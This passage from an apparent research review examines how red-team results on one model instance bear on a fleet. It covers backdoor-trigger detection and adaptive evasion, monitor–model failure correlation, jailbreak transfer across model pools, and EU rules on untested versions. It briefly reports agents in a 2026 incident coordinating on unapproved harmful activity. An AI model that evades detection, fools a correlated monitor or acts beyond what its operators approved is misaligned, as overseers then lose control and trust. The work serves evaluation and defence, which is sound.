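where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that fragment's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. A fragment with a very high *z* is one that this particular fine-tune treats unusually. On two models with about 360 million parameters, the top-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases.

The method failed against attackers who adapted to it. It succeeded in 0 of 16 cases against one kind of evasion and 0 of 2 against another, which left the trigger working every time. The method also finds a trace of the trigger but not what makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the inspected weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

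Tampering can also be harder to detect in larger models. Lelle used a simpler statistic that flags suspicious fine-tunes without identifying the trigger. It separated poisoned from clean fine-tunes perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it ranked a poisoned one above a clean one only 65% of the time (chance is 50%). In the larger model, the random seed changed the statistic more than the poison did, so ordinary variation between training runs hid the tampering.

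Weights can reveal things that the training data does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying a subliminally acquired trait from the student model's weight changes alone, which would be useful when the data is missing or looks harmless. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network and under standard assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Khilar notes that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data.

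If inspection finds a trigger in one copy, every copy with identical weights has it too. A developer can confirm that the weights are identical by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes. A model fine-tuned or distilled from the original has different weights and needs its own inspection.

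## What can a test of one instance show about a fleet?

A developer with thousands of instances cannot search each one for new weaknesses. In practice, a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws before others do) tests one instance, and the developer draws conclusions about the rest. If the red team finds nothing, the developer can conclude that the fleet is safe only by assuming that the tested instance resembles the others in the ways that matter to an attacker, that the test covered the attacks the fleet will face, and that the clean result was not luck.

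### Are the instances alike?

We can safely assume that exact copies with the same system prompt, tools and filters resemble each other, but outsiders can rarely confirm that they are using such copies. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a model's public name determines where a request goes, not which weights, filters or software produce the answer. Providers often change these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held.

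For two months, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 responses. Each response included a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration behind it. Every name, including the dated ones that researchers usually treat as frozen versions, returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The most common code for each name accounted for at most 18.8% of its responses.

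A new code does not necessarily mean new behaviour. OpenAI does not say exactly what the codes track, and some new codes may reflect only a change of hardware. Studies of the outputs found fewer changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 services it monitored every hour for more than four months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial differences between companies hosting the same model, and within single companies over time.

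The best reply to this objection is that the instances need not be identical and testers can measure their similarity. In the twin study, twins had nearly identical vulnerability profiles, so a test of one was good evidence about the other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from one developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses in an earlier attack competition. But in the twin study, a new pretraining run or new safety examples made the profiles much less alike, so a shared origin alone is a poor guarantee of similarity. Regulators face the same problem when they decide whether two versions are similar enough to share a test result.

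Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two ways to check that a service still runs the tested system. The provider could run the model on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration, or an outsider could compare the service's answers with a stored sample. The second method needs no help from the provider, but a provider that knows the test questions could tune a changed system to pass.

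### Does the test cover the attacks?

Testing a model on a fixed list of attacks shows whether it resists those attacks, but real attackers change their approach when they fail. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Fixed injections seldom got past the best-scoring defences. When the attacker could see each outcome and revise the injection, the success rate against those defences was as high as 50%.

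Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows more generally that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use, because every failure could lie among inputs the test left out. Kaur also compared two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Those questions come from ordinary use, so the result does not show whether the collections resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a comparison with them.

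Testers can respond by adapting their attacks, as real attackers do. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends competitions for this reason. In the prompt injection competition it discusses, participants successfully attacked all 13 models. They had only one turn, but they could see the whole conversation before writing an injection, which gave them more information than most real attackers have. Dziemian and colleagues report that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end of the competition, so a longer one would probably have found more.

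A failed search is good evidence of safety only if the same search would have broken an unsafe model. In an example with invented figures, Kaur supposes that a red team's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the odds only by a third. Red teams should therefore first try their methods on a model with known weaknesses and report how often they work there, but few do this.

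No search covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer has to limit the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that only a threat model can define. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, resources and information, and what counts as success. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for testers to fix the permitted number of attempts in advance. A test can support the claim that ten skilled people failed to break this version in 40 hours each, but not the claim that this version is secure.

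### Could the result be luck?

This is the easiest of the three assumptions to check. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a test with 520 prompts will still find no failures 59% of the time. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for prompts of the same kind is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

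The trials also have to be independent, and prompts built from the same template are not. If each template supplies *k* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. Adaptive attacks reduce the count much further. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning, not a hundred. A second trial would be a fresh campaign, preferably by someone else.

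Published results do not always make clear what they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave at least one harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, but the report does not give the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful.

When failures are fairly common, adding prompts removes most of the risk that a test will miss them. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, and almost 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that for very rare failures, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

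How much a clean record shows also depends on whether the attacker keeps any progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten test runs at each. If every failure sends it back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing within 169 single-step attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same limit for only 10 attempts. These tests measure capability, not manipulation, but an attacker in a long conversation may also keep some progress after a refusal.

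### A break and a clean result

A red team that breaks an instance and reproduces the result has proved that this instance has a weakness. A clean result proves much less, because the next attack might succeed. Kaur calculates that a reproduced break with a 1% chance of being a false alarm multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output by 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds, since a capable model that rarely produces the output would usually pass too.

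A clean result can be strong evidence about how often a model fails. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. Even one failure in 520 favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail on about five of the prompts. At these rates, then, a clean result and a single failure don't conflict, though Kaur says that the first outweighs the second.

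The difference also matters when the developer reasons about other instances. In the twin study, a prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model was nearly three times as likely as a random prompt to do the same on a model from another training run with the same data.

It is less safe to infer that a prompt that isn't reliable on one model won't be reliable on another. Chang and colleagues report that 17.0% of prompts were reliable on exactly one of two models from separate runs on the same data, so about 11% of the prompts that were not reliable on the first model were reliable on the second. Out of 3,212 prompts, that is about 270 reliable jailbreaks that a test of the first model would not have identified as reliable. For twins the share was about 7% instead of 11%, and some of that came from prompts close to the threshold. Among twelve models trained on one data recipe, only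 215 prompts, or 6.7%, worked no more than one time in ten on every model.

### Variation that one instance cannot reveal

However thoroughly a red team tests one instance, it learns nothing about how much instances differ. The usual estimate of variance from *n* results is

*s*² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1),

and with a single instance this is zero divided by zero. More prompts and more sampled answers make the one result more precise, but they are still results from one instance.

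Suppose every instance in fleet A resists a certain attack, while in fleet B the attack always works on 30% of the instances and never on the others. A tester who picks one instance at random from fleet B has a 70% chance of getting a resistant one. The attack would then fail on that instance even if the tester tried it a thousand times, just as it would in fleet A.

An average success rate does not show how often an attacker will complete a task with several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a task has two steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time on average. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with two attempts completes the task 1% of the time. But if a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in a tenth of campaigns and fail in the rest, the attacker completes it 10% of the time. A difference between instances could be such a factor.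 Their method therefore requires that success rates in deployment never exceed those measured in the test, whatever has happened before. They call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it.

### How many instances to test

To learn about the spread, the developer has to test several instances. Suppose a share *q* of the fleet would fail a certain test. If a tester draws *m* instances at random, all of them pass with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the exact 95% upper bound on the share that would fail:

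*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

| Instances tested, all of which pass | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One clean result rules out only a fleet in which more than 95% of instances would fail. Factories use the same calculation to choose sample sizes. Quality Digest, a magazine for quality engineers, also gives 59 as the number of faultless samples needed for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the items are good.

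The formula is for a very large fleet. For a small one, the tester can use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for each tested instance leaving the pool. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals* (Scholz, 2007) derives the exact bounds. If a fleet has 20 different models and ten randomly chosen ones pass, the upper bound is three failing models out of 20, or 15%, compared with 26% by the simple formula.

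The bound applies only if testers draw instances at random, with each equally likely to be chosen. Testers often choose the newest version or the one that is easiest to reach instead. Han and Takahashi say that their audit of public fine-tunes favours well-documented models, so even a perfect result would not have set a limit for public fine-tunes in general. A tester who draws 59 copies of the same weights with the same settings has tested one model 59 times, which supports a claim about those copies but not about other models.

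Testing a properly drawn sample can put an upper bound on the share of weak instances, but that gives little protection against an attacker who can choose which instances to target. If 5% of instances are weak, a random user has a 5% chance of meeting one. An attacker who can try 100 randomly chosen instances has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who knows which version is oldest may need only one try. To show that no instance in a fleet fails a certain test, the developer would have to run that test on every distinct model and configuration.

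### More seeds or more base models

Often the aim is to estimate an average, such as how often models made by a certain recipe give in. The precision depends on how the tested models are related. For *n*_B base models, with *n*_S post-training seeds each and *n*_Q prompts for each resulting model, the variance of the estimated average is

σ²_B / *n*_B + σ²_S / (*n*_B × *n*_S) + σ²_Q / (*n*_B × *n*_S × *n*_Q).

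Here σ²_B is the variance between base models, σ²_S the variance between seeds on the same base model, and σ²_Q the variance between results on individual prompts, including sampling noise. The last term assumes that each model gets its own random prompts. If all models get the same list, an unusually hard or easy list shifts every result in the same direction, and adding models does not average out that shift.

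With thousands of prompts, the last term is small. In the twin study, base models accounted for 32% of the variance in how often a model broke, and post-training seeds for 19%. Using these shares as the variances, two designs that both test four models compare as follows:

| Design | Calculation | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, four seeds | 32 + 19/4 | 36.75 |
| Four base models, one seed each | 32/4 + 19/4 | 12.75 |

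An estimate from a single model has a variance of 51. Adding three more seeds on the same base model removes about a quarter of that, compared with three quarters for adding three more base models. Even unlimited seeds on one base model would leave a variance of 32. The split of variance between seeds and base models is uncertain, but whatever it is, spreading the same number of models over more base models can never increase the variance. Doing so costs far more, though, because each new base model needs its own pretraining run.

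The study's measured errors follow the same pattern. They are in percentage points of the automatic judge's success rate:

| Base models | Seeds for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

Chang and colleagues calculate that reducing the error to one point would take twelve base models with one seed each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of seeds would be enough.

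An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the real differences between the data recipes, whose averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This is why comparing one model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. For recipes at least two points apart, the order was wrong 14.8% of the time. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because each six-model average included the model being compared.

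Extra seeds help even less with estimating the vulnerability profile, which shows what prompts work. One model's profile had a reliability of 0.759 as an estimate of the average profile for its data recipe. Using two base models raised this to 0.863, and using three raised it to 0.904. By the study's formula, unlimited seeds on one base model would raise it to only about 0.82.

If a developer's whole fleet comes from one pretraining run, testing a sample of its fine-tunes can reasonably support conclusions about the fleet, because every instance shares that run's peculiarities. The results are a poor basis for predicting how the next pretraining run will behave. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new run may need its own red-teaming even when the data stay the same.

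### Testing a real fleet

A developer can draw up the fleet's family tree, with its pretraining runs, releases, fine-tunes and configurations, and then sample each branch separately. Suppose a company runs 900 different fine-tunes of a current model and 100 of an older one. A random draw of ten would miss the older branch 35% of the time. If the company instead draws ten from each branch and all pass, it can say with 95% confidence, for each branch, that at most 26% of the fine-tunes would fail. It can estimate the risk to an average user by weighting the branches by how much people use them, but for an attacker who can choose which model to target, it should look at the worst branch.

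Test results hold only until the system changes. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning, and changing the system prompt can matter too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a line to its coding tool's system prompt to make answers shorter. Several weeks of tests showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Two other changes had reached different groups of users at different times, so the combined effect at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes that system prompt. This case concerned code quality, but a narrow test could also miss a new weakness to manipulation.

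Businesses that use someone else's model need their own checks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they write down what the model must do, build a set of tests for each risk, and hold back a new version until it passes. Its small trial ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models through a web interface that showed only the models' names. The researchers therefore could not identify the exact versions, which is the problem that Ristea and Mavroudis describe.

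Replaying known attacks takes little enough effort to do on every variant. When the red team breaks one variant, it can add the attack to the set and run it against the whole fleet within hours. This catches weaknesses that variants share and shows which variants differ. But a variant that passes has only resisted old attacks, and the gap between fixed and adaptive injections on Qwen3-4B shows that this can be weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

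Some variants therefore need a new search for attacks. CAISI notes that attacks that break robust models tend to work on weaker ones too, so much of the effort should go into the most robust variant. But attacks that break it are rare and expensive to find, and the evidence that attacks carry over this way comes from different developers' models, not from variants of one model. If the search fails, the developer also learns little about the weaker variants. It makes sense to keep part of the budget for a random sample of variants, and part for those that look risky, such as variants fine-tuned on general instructions.

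The red team should also attack the complete system, with its filters and tools, because that is what users and attackers interact with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without such filters, so a test of the model alone would have overstated the danger from those jailbreaks. But testing only the filtered system can hide weaknesses that reappear if a filter fails or if another product uses the same model without one. Anthropic's prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a developer who relaxes a filter to fix this needs to repeat the test, because the original results apply only to the old settings.

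## Is a fleet of identical copies safer than a varied one?

A fleet of identical copies is easiest to test, but an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. An attack on a varied fleet is less likely to succeed against every model but more likely to succeed against at least one. The varied fleet is therefore safer if many models must fail to cause harm, but not if one failure is enough.

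### One attack on a hundred models

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of breaking any given model. A fleet of 100 identical copies that always respond alike has a 1% chance of losing all 100 and a 99% chance of losing none. With 100 independent models, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but the chance that all of them break is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The expected number of broken models is one in both cases, but with identical copies the damage comes in rare failures of the whole fleet rather than frequent failures of a few models.

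Real fleets lie somewhere between, because their models share some weaknesses and not others. In every row of this table, each model still has a 1% chance of falling:

| How the 100 models are related | At least one falls | All fall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent groups of ten identical copies | 10% | Almost never |
| Half of each model's risk comes from a weakness that all share, half from its own weaknesses | 40% | 0.5% |
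| One attack in 50 is strong, and a strong attack breaks each model half the time | 2% | Almost never |
| Independent models | 63% | Almost never |

Partial variety can combine the drawbacks of both extremes. The fleet with one shared weakness has half the identical copies' risk of total failure and nearly two thirds of the independent models' risk of at least one failure. The correlation between failures in any two of its models is about 0.5. The correlation is about the same in the fleet that faces occasional strong attacks, but that fleet almost never fails completely and instead loses about 50 models at a time. The correlation between pairs of models therefore does not determine how a whole fleet will fail.

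The example assumes that identical copies respond alike. If random sampling determines whether the attack works, each copy gives the attacker an independent try, and the chance of at least one success is again 63%.

### Harms that take one failure and harms that take many

If 100 assistants all hold the same password, an attacker needs only one of them to reveal it. Similarly, once one model has written dangerous instructions, anyone can copy them. The risk of such harms depends on the chance that at least one model is manipulated, so identical copies are safer than independent models that are equally hard to manipulate. In practice, the models in a varied fleet differ in how well they resist manipulation, and an attacker will look for the weakest.

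A weak model can also undermine a stronger one that relies on it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted two kinds of forged records among files that coding agents had to search. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, it accepted the false claim in one of 180 tests for each kind. When it delegated the search to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted the claim in 20 tests for the first kind and 75 for the second, compared with 22 and 136 for Haiku alone. There were no errors when a second Opus 5 did the search, so the weaker helper caused the errors, not delegation itself.

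Other harms depend on many failures at once. If one clinic's booking assistant stops working, patients can call another clinic, but not if every clinic uses the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls this a single point of failure. A few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all three sectors at the same time. The report adds that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

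Agents that act together are another example. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) point to the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few agents refused. A more varied group might have included more agents that refused or raised the alarm, though the incident cannot show that.

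### How many attacks break a whole pool?

An attack success rate describes one model, and a transfer rate describes how far one attack spreads. An attacker who faces many models can do something in between, which is to collect a handful of attacks that together break most of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of how large that handful must be:

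systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models / number of models.

The value is 0.1 if one attack breaks all ten models in a pool, and 1 if every model needs its own attack. It is also set to 1 when no set of attacks breaks the chosen share of the models.

Two invented pools of six models can look the same on the usual measures even though one takes twice as many attacks to break. In both pools, a tester who tailors an attack to each model breaks all six, so the individual success rates are the same. An attack built on the first model also breaks the second and third in both pools, so a transfer test that starts from that model gives the same result too. In one pool, a second attack breaks the remaining three models, so two attacks are enough to break all six. In the other, each of the remaining three needs its own attack, for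 a total of four. Dividing the number of attacks by the number of models gives 0.33 for the first pool and 0.67 for the second. Trying every model's attacks on every other model would reveal the difference here, but could still miss attacks designed to break several models at once.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build a set step by step. They search for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, remove the models it breaks, and repeat the search on the rest. The result can overstate the number of attacks an attacker needs, because a better search might find attacks that break more models.

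The researchers first tested the measure on three pools of 20 small networks that read handwritten digits. Breaking the pool took more attacks when the networks differed in design and training than when they differed only in their starting weights. The varied networks were also slightly more accurate, so some may have been individually harder to fool. In a second test, they trained 20 varied networks on labels from a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the networks fell substantially, while the individual success rates hardly changed.

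The language-model experiments compared pools of models before and after distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on reasoning text written by a stronger model. One pool had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five developers. The models in both pools learned first from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus. The attacks were suffixes added to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of attacks per request, calculated from the published values.

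| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 text | After Claude Opus text as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Text from the DeepSeek-R1 teacher caused most of the damage in the pool of eight models, but text from the Opus teacher caused most of it in the pool of six. Although the eight models came from five companies, about two attacks were enough to break half of them even before distillation.

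The decline may have come from weaker refusals rather than more shared weaknesses. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and models that refuse less take fewer attacks to break, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of breaking each of eight models, breaking all eight takes 4.4 attacks on average. At 60%, it takes 3.5, with no increase in correlation. The measure therefore depends on both how often models break and how much their weaknesses overlap.

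Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have some evidence of a separate effect. In a third pool, of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. But the two measures could fall at different rates even among independent models. The study also has no comparison pool in which each model learns from a different teacher, so it cannot separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of further training. Another limitation is that the original models in the six-model pool had no safety training, so the attacks on them were not overcoming learned refusals.

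### The wider argument about monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Computer security experts have long used the comparison for networks where every machine runs the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

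In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order and taking the best remaining candidate on their own ranking. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would judge the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

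Raghavan later co-wrote a more sceptical assessment, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the firms use. Hedden and Raghavan take the objection that separate algorithms bring in more information more seriously, but reply that one algorithm could combine the separate judgements. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates produced the best hires, separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They concede that such a combined algorithm may be impractical to build. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss from monoculture in a hiring market has a limit, and concludes that monoculture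 does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

These reassurances apply only partly to attacks on language models. In hiring, a person who takes one job is no longer available for the others, so firms with the same ranking have to choose different people. But an attacker can use the same jailbreak on one copy after another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their conclusion may not hold when more than one chooser can pick the same candidate. If every film award used the same ranking, one actor could win them all.

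Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of "gaming" is closer to the problem of attacks. Learning to fool an algorithm is more rewarding when everyone uses it, because the same trick works everywhere. They suggest that averaging several algorithms would reduce this reward, since a trick that fools one of them would have less effect on the combined result.

### Variety as a second check

If a developer uses different models to serve different users, each additional model is another one that an attacker might be able to manipulate. But if the models check each other's work, an attack has to get past more than one of them, so variety can protect even against harms that a single successful attack could cause.

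Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the formula for a program that one AI system writes and another reviews. The same arithmetic works for a model and a monitor that watches it:

chance that both fail = (chance that the model fails × chance that the monitor fails) + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the model and its monitor tend to fail on the same inputs. If each fails on 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they always fail together, 10% get past both and the monitor adds no protection. Ghanem warns that buying the monitor from another company is weak evidence that the failures are independent, because both companies probably trained on much of the same public text.

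Combining models can reduce failures even if the models are only partly independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-defence program using different models and programming languages, then ran 48 of the versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to follow.

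Voting helped less in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of the shortfall may come from weaker models in the vote rather than from shared errors.

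Choosing models for their differences modestly reduces errors. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their answers compress together, then selected groups of five. The most varied groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than random groups of similar ability. All three studies measured ordinary mistakes, and the benefit may be smaller against attackers, who can search for inputs that fool every model in a group.

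### Testing and repairing the fleet

Identical copies are much easier to test and repair. A red team's findings on one copy apply to the rest, and a single update can fix them all. In a varied fleet, testers have to sample many variants before they can conclude much about the rest. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to detect and remove if one algorithm makes every decision.

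But identical copies are not always easy to repair. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after release disrupts the services that depend on it, and that one model may have too many uses for anyone to test them all beforehand. If an update introduces a new weakness, every copy that receives it has that weakness. Releasing the update in stages reduces that risk but requires running two versions for a while.

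A varied fleet costs more than one of identical copies, and the cheapest kinds of variety probably add the least independence. Fine-tunes of one released model inherit many of its weaknesses. A new pretraining run on the same data costs far more, but in the twin study the jailbreaks that worked best on one run worked nearly as well on another.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when retraining on the same data helps. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting an input wrong. If the error depends only on chance in each training run, the probability that three runs all make it is 0.1%. If the error occurs because the data lack a relevant example, all three runs may fail together, keeping the probability near 10%. Only more independent data can then reduce it. For jailbreaks, this suggests that retraining may remove weaknesses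 due to chance but not those due to a gap in the safety examples.

A developer can choose a different arrangement for each kind of harm. It could run identical copies of its most robust model wherever a single leak would be serious, add a monitor trained on different data, and keep another company's model ready for outages. The backup needs red-teaming too, because an attacker who can cause an outage can choose when users depend on the backup.

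## What evidence do regulators and developers accept for untested versions?

No developer can have outside experts test every version of a model, so regulators have to decide when results for one version can replace tests of another. The European Union has rules for this. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from the models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

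Providers can comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety rules are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It names four risks that every provider must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of people by models. Jailbreaks matter here mainly because they can defeat the safeguards against these harms. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

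### The "similarly safe or safer" model

Under the Code, a provider can avoid some outside scrutiny of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The reference must have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result reported to the Commission's AI Office, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference well, a condition the Code treats as met for the provider's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

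The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if:

- the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although minor gains in capability are acceptable if they do not materially increase the risk;
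- the provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or similar features that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

A model can therefore qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk. The comparison is also between single versions, so a chat model's status does not automatically cover a version with new tools. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

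The Code doesn't say how large a "negligible" margin is, though its size affects which models pass. Suppose an exact copy of the reference model takes ten benchmarks of 200 questions each, and both models have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any try. With no margin, the copy would pass all ten comparisons about 0.1% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a margin of about 13 percentage points, which would also let through some models that are more capable than the reference. Longer benchmarks would allow a smaller margin.

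### What a provider can skip

The main exemption is from evaluation by independent outside experts, which the Code otherwise requires in addition to the provider's own tests. After release, the provider also need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and need not publish a summary of that report.

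Under these rules, an "untested" version is one that no outsider has tested, because the provider must still test the model itself. Those tests must cover how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and they must go deeper the more the safety verdict relies on those safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same rules, also requires the provider to justify any claim of similarity in its report to the AI Office.

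A provider that updates a model can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply. But if it deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. Further post-training, new tools and more computing time per answer can count as such changes. The provider is the first to judge whether a change is material.

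### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pretraining run. Everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, and the provider remains responsible for it throughout.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A fine-tuner who cannot find out or estimate the original amount uses a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. For a model trained with 10²⁶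 operations, the fixed threshold is stricter, at a tenth of the usual one.

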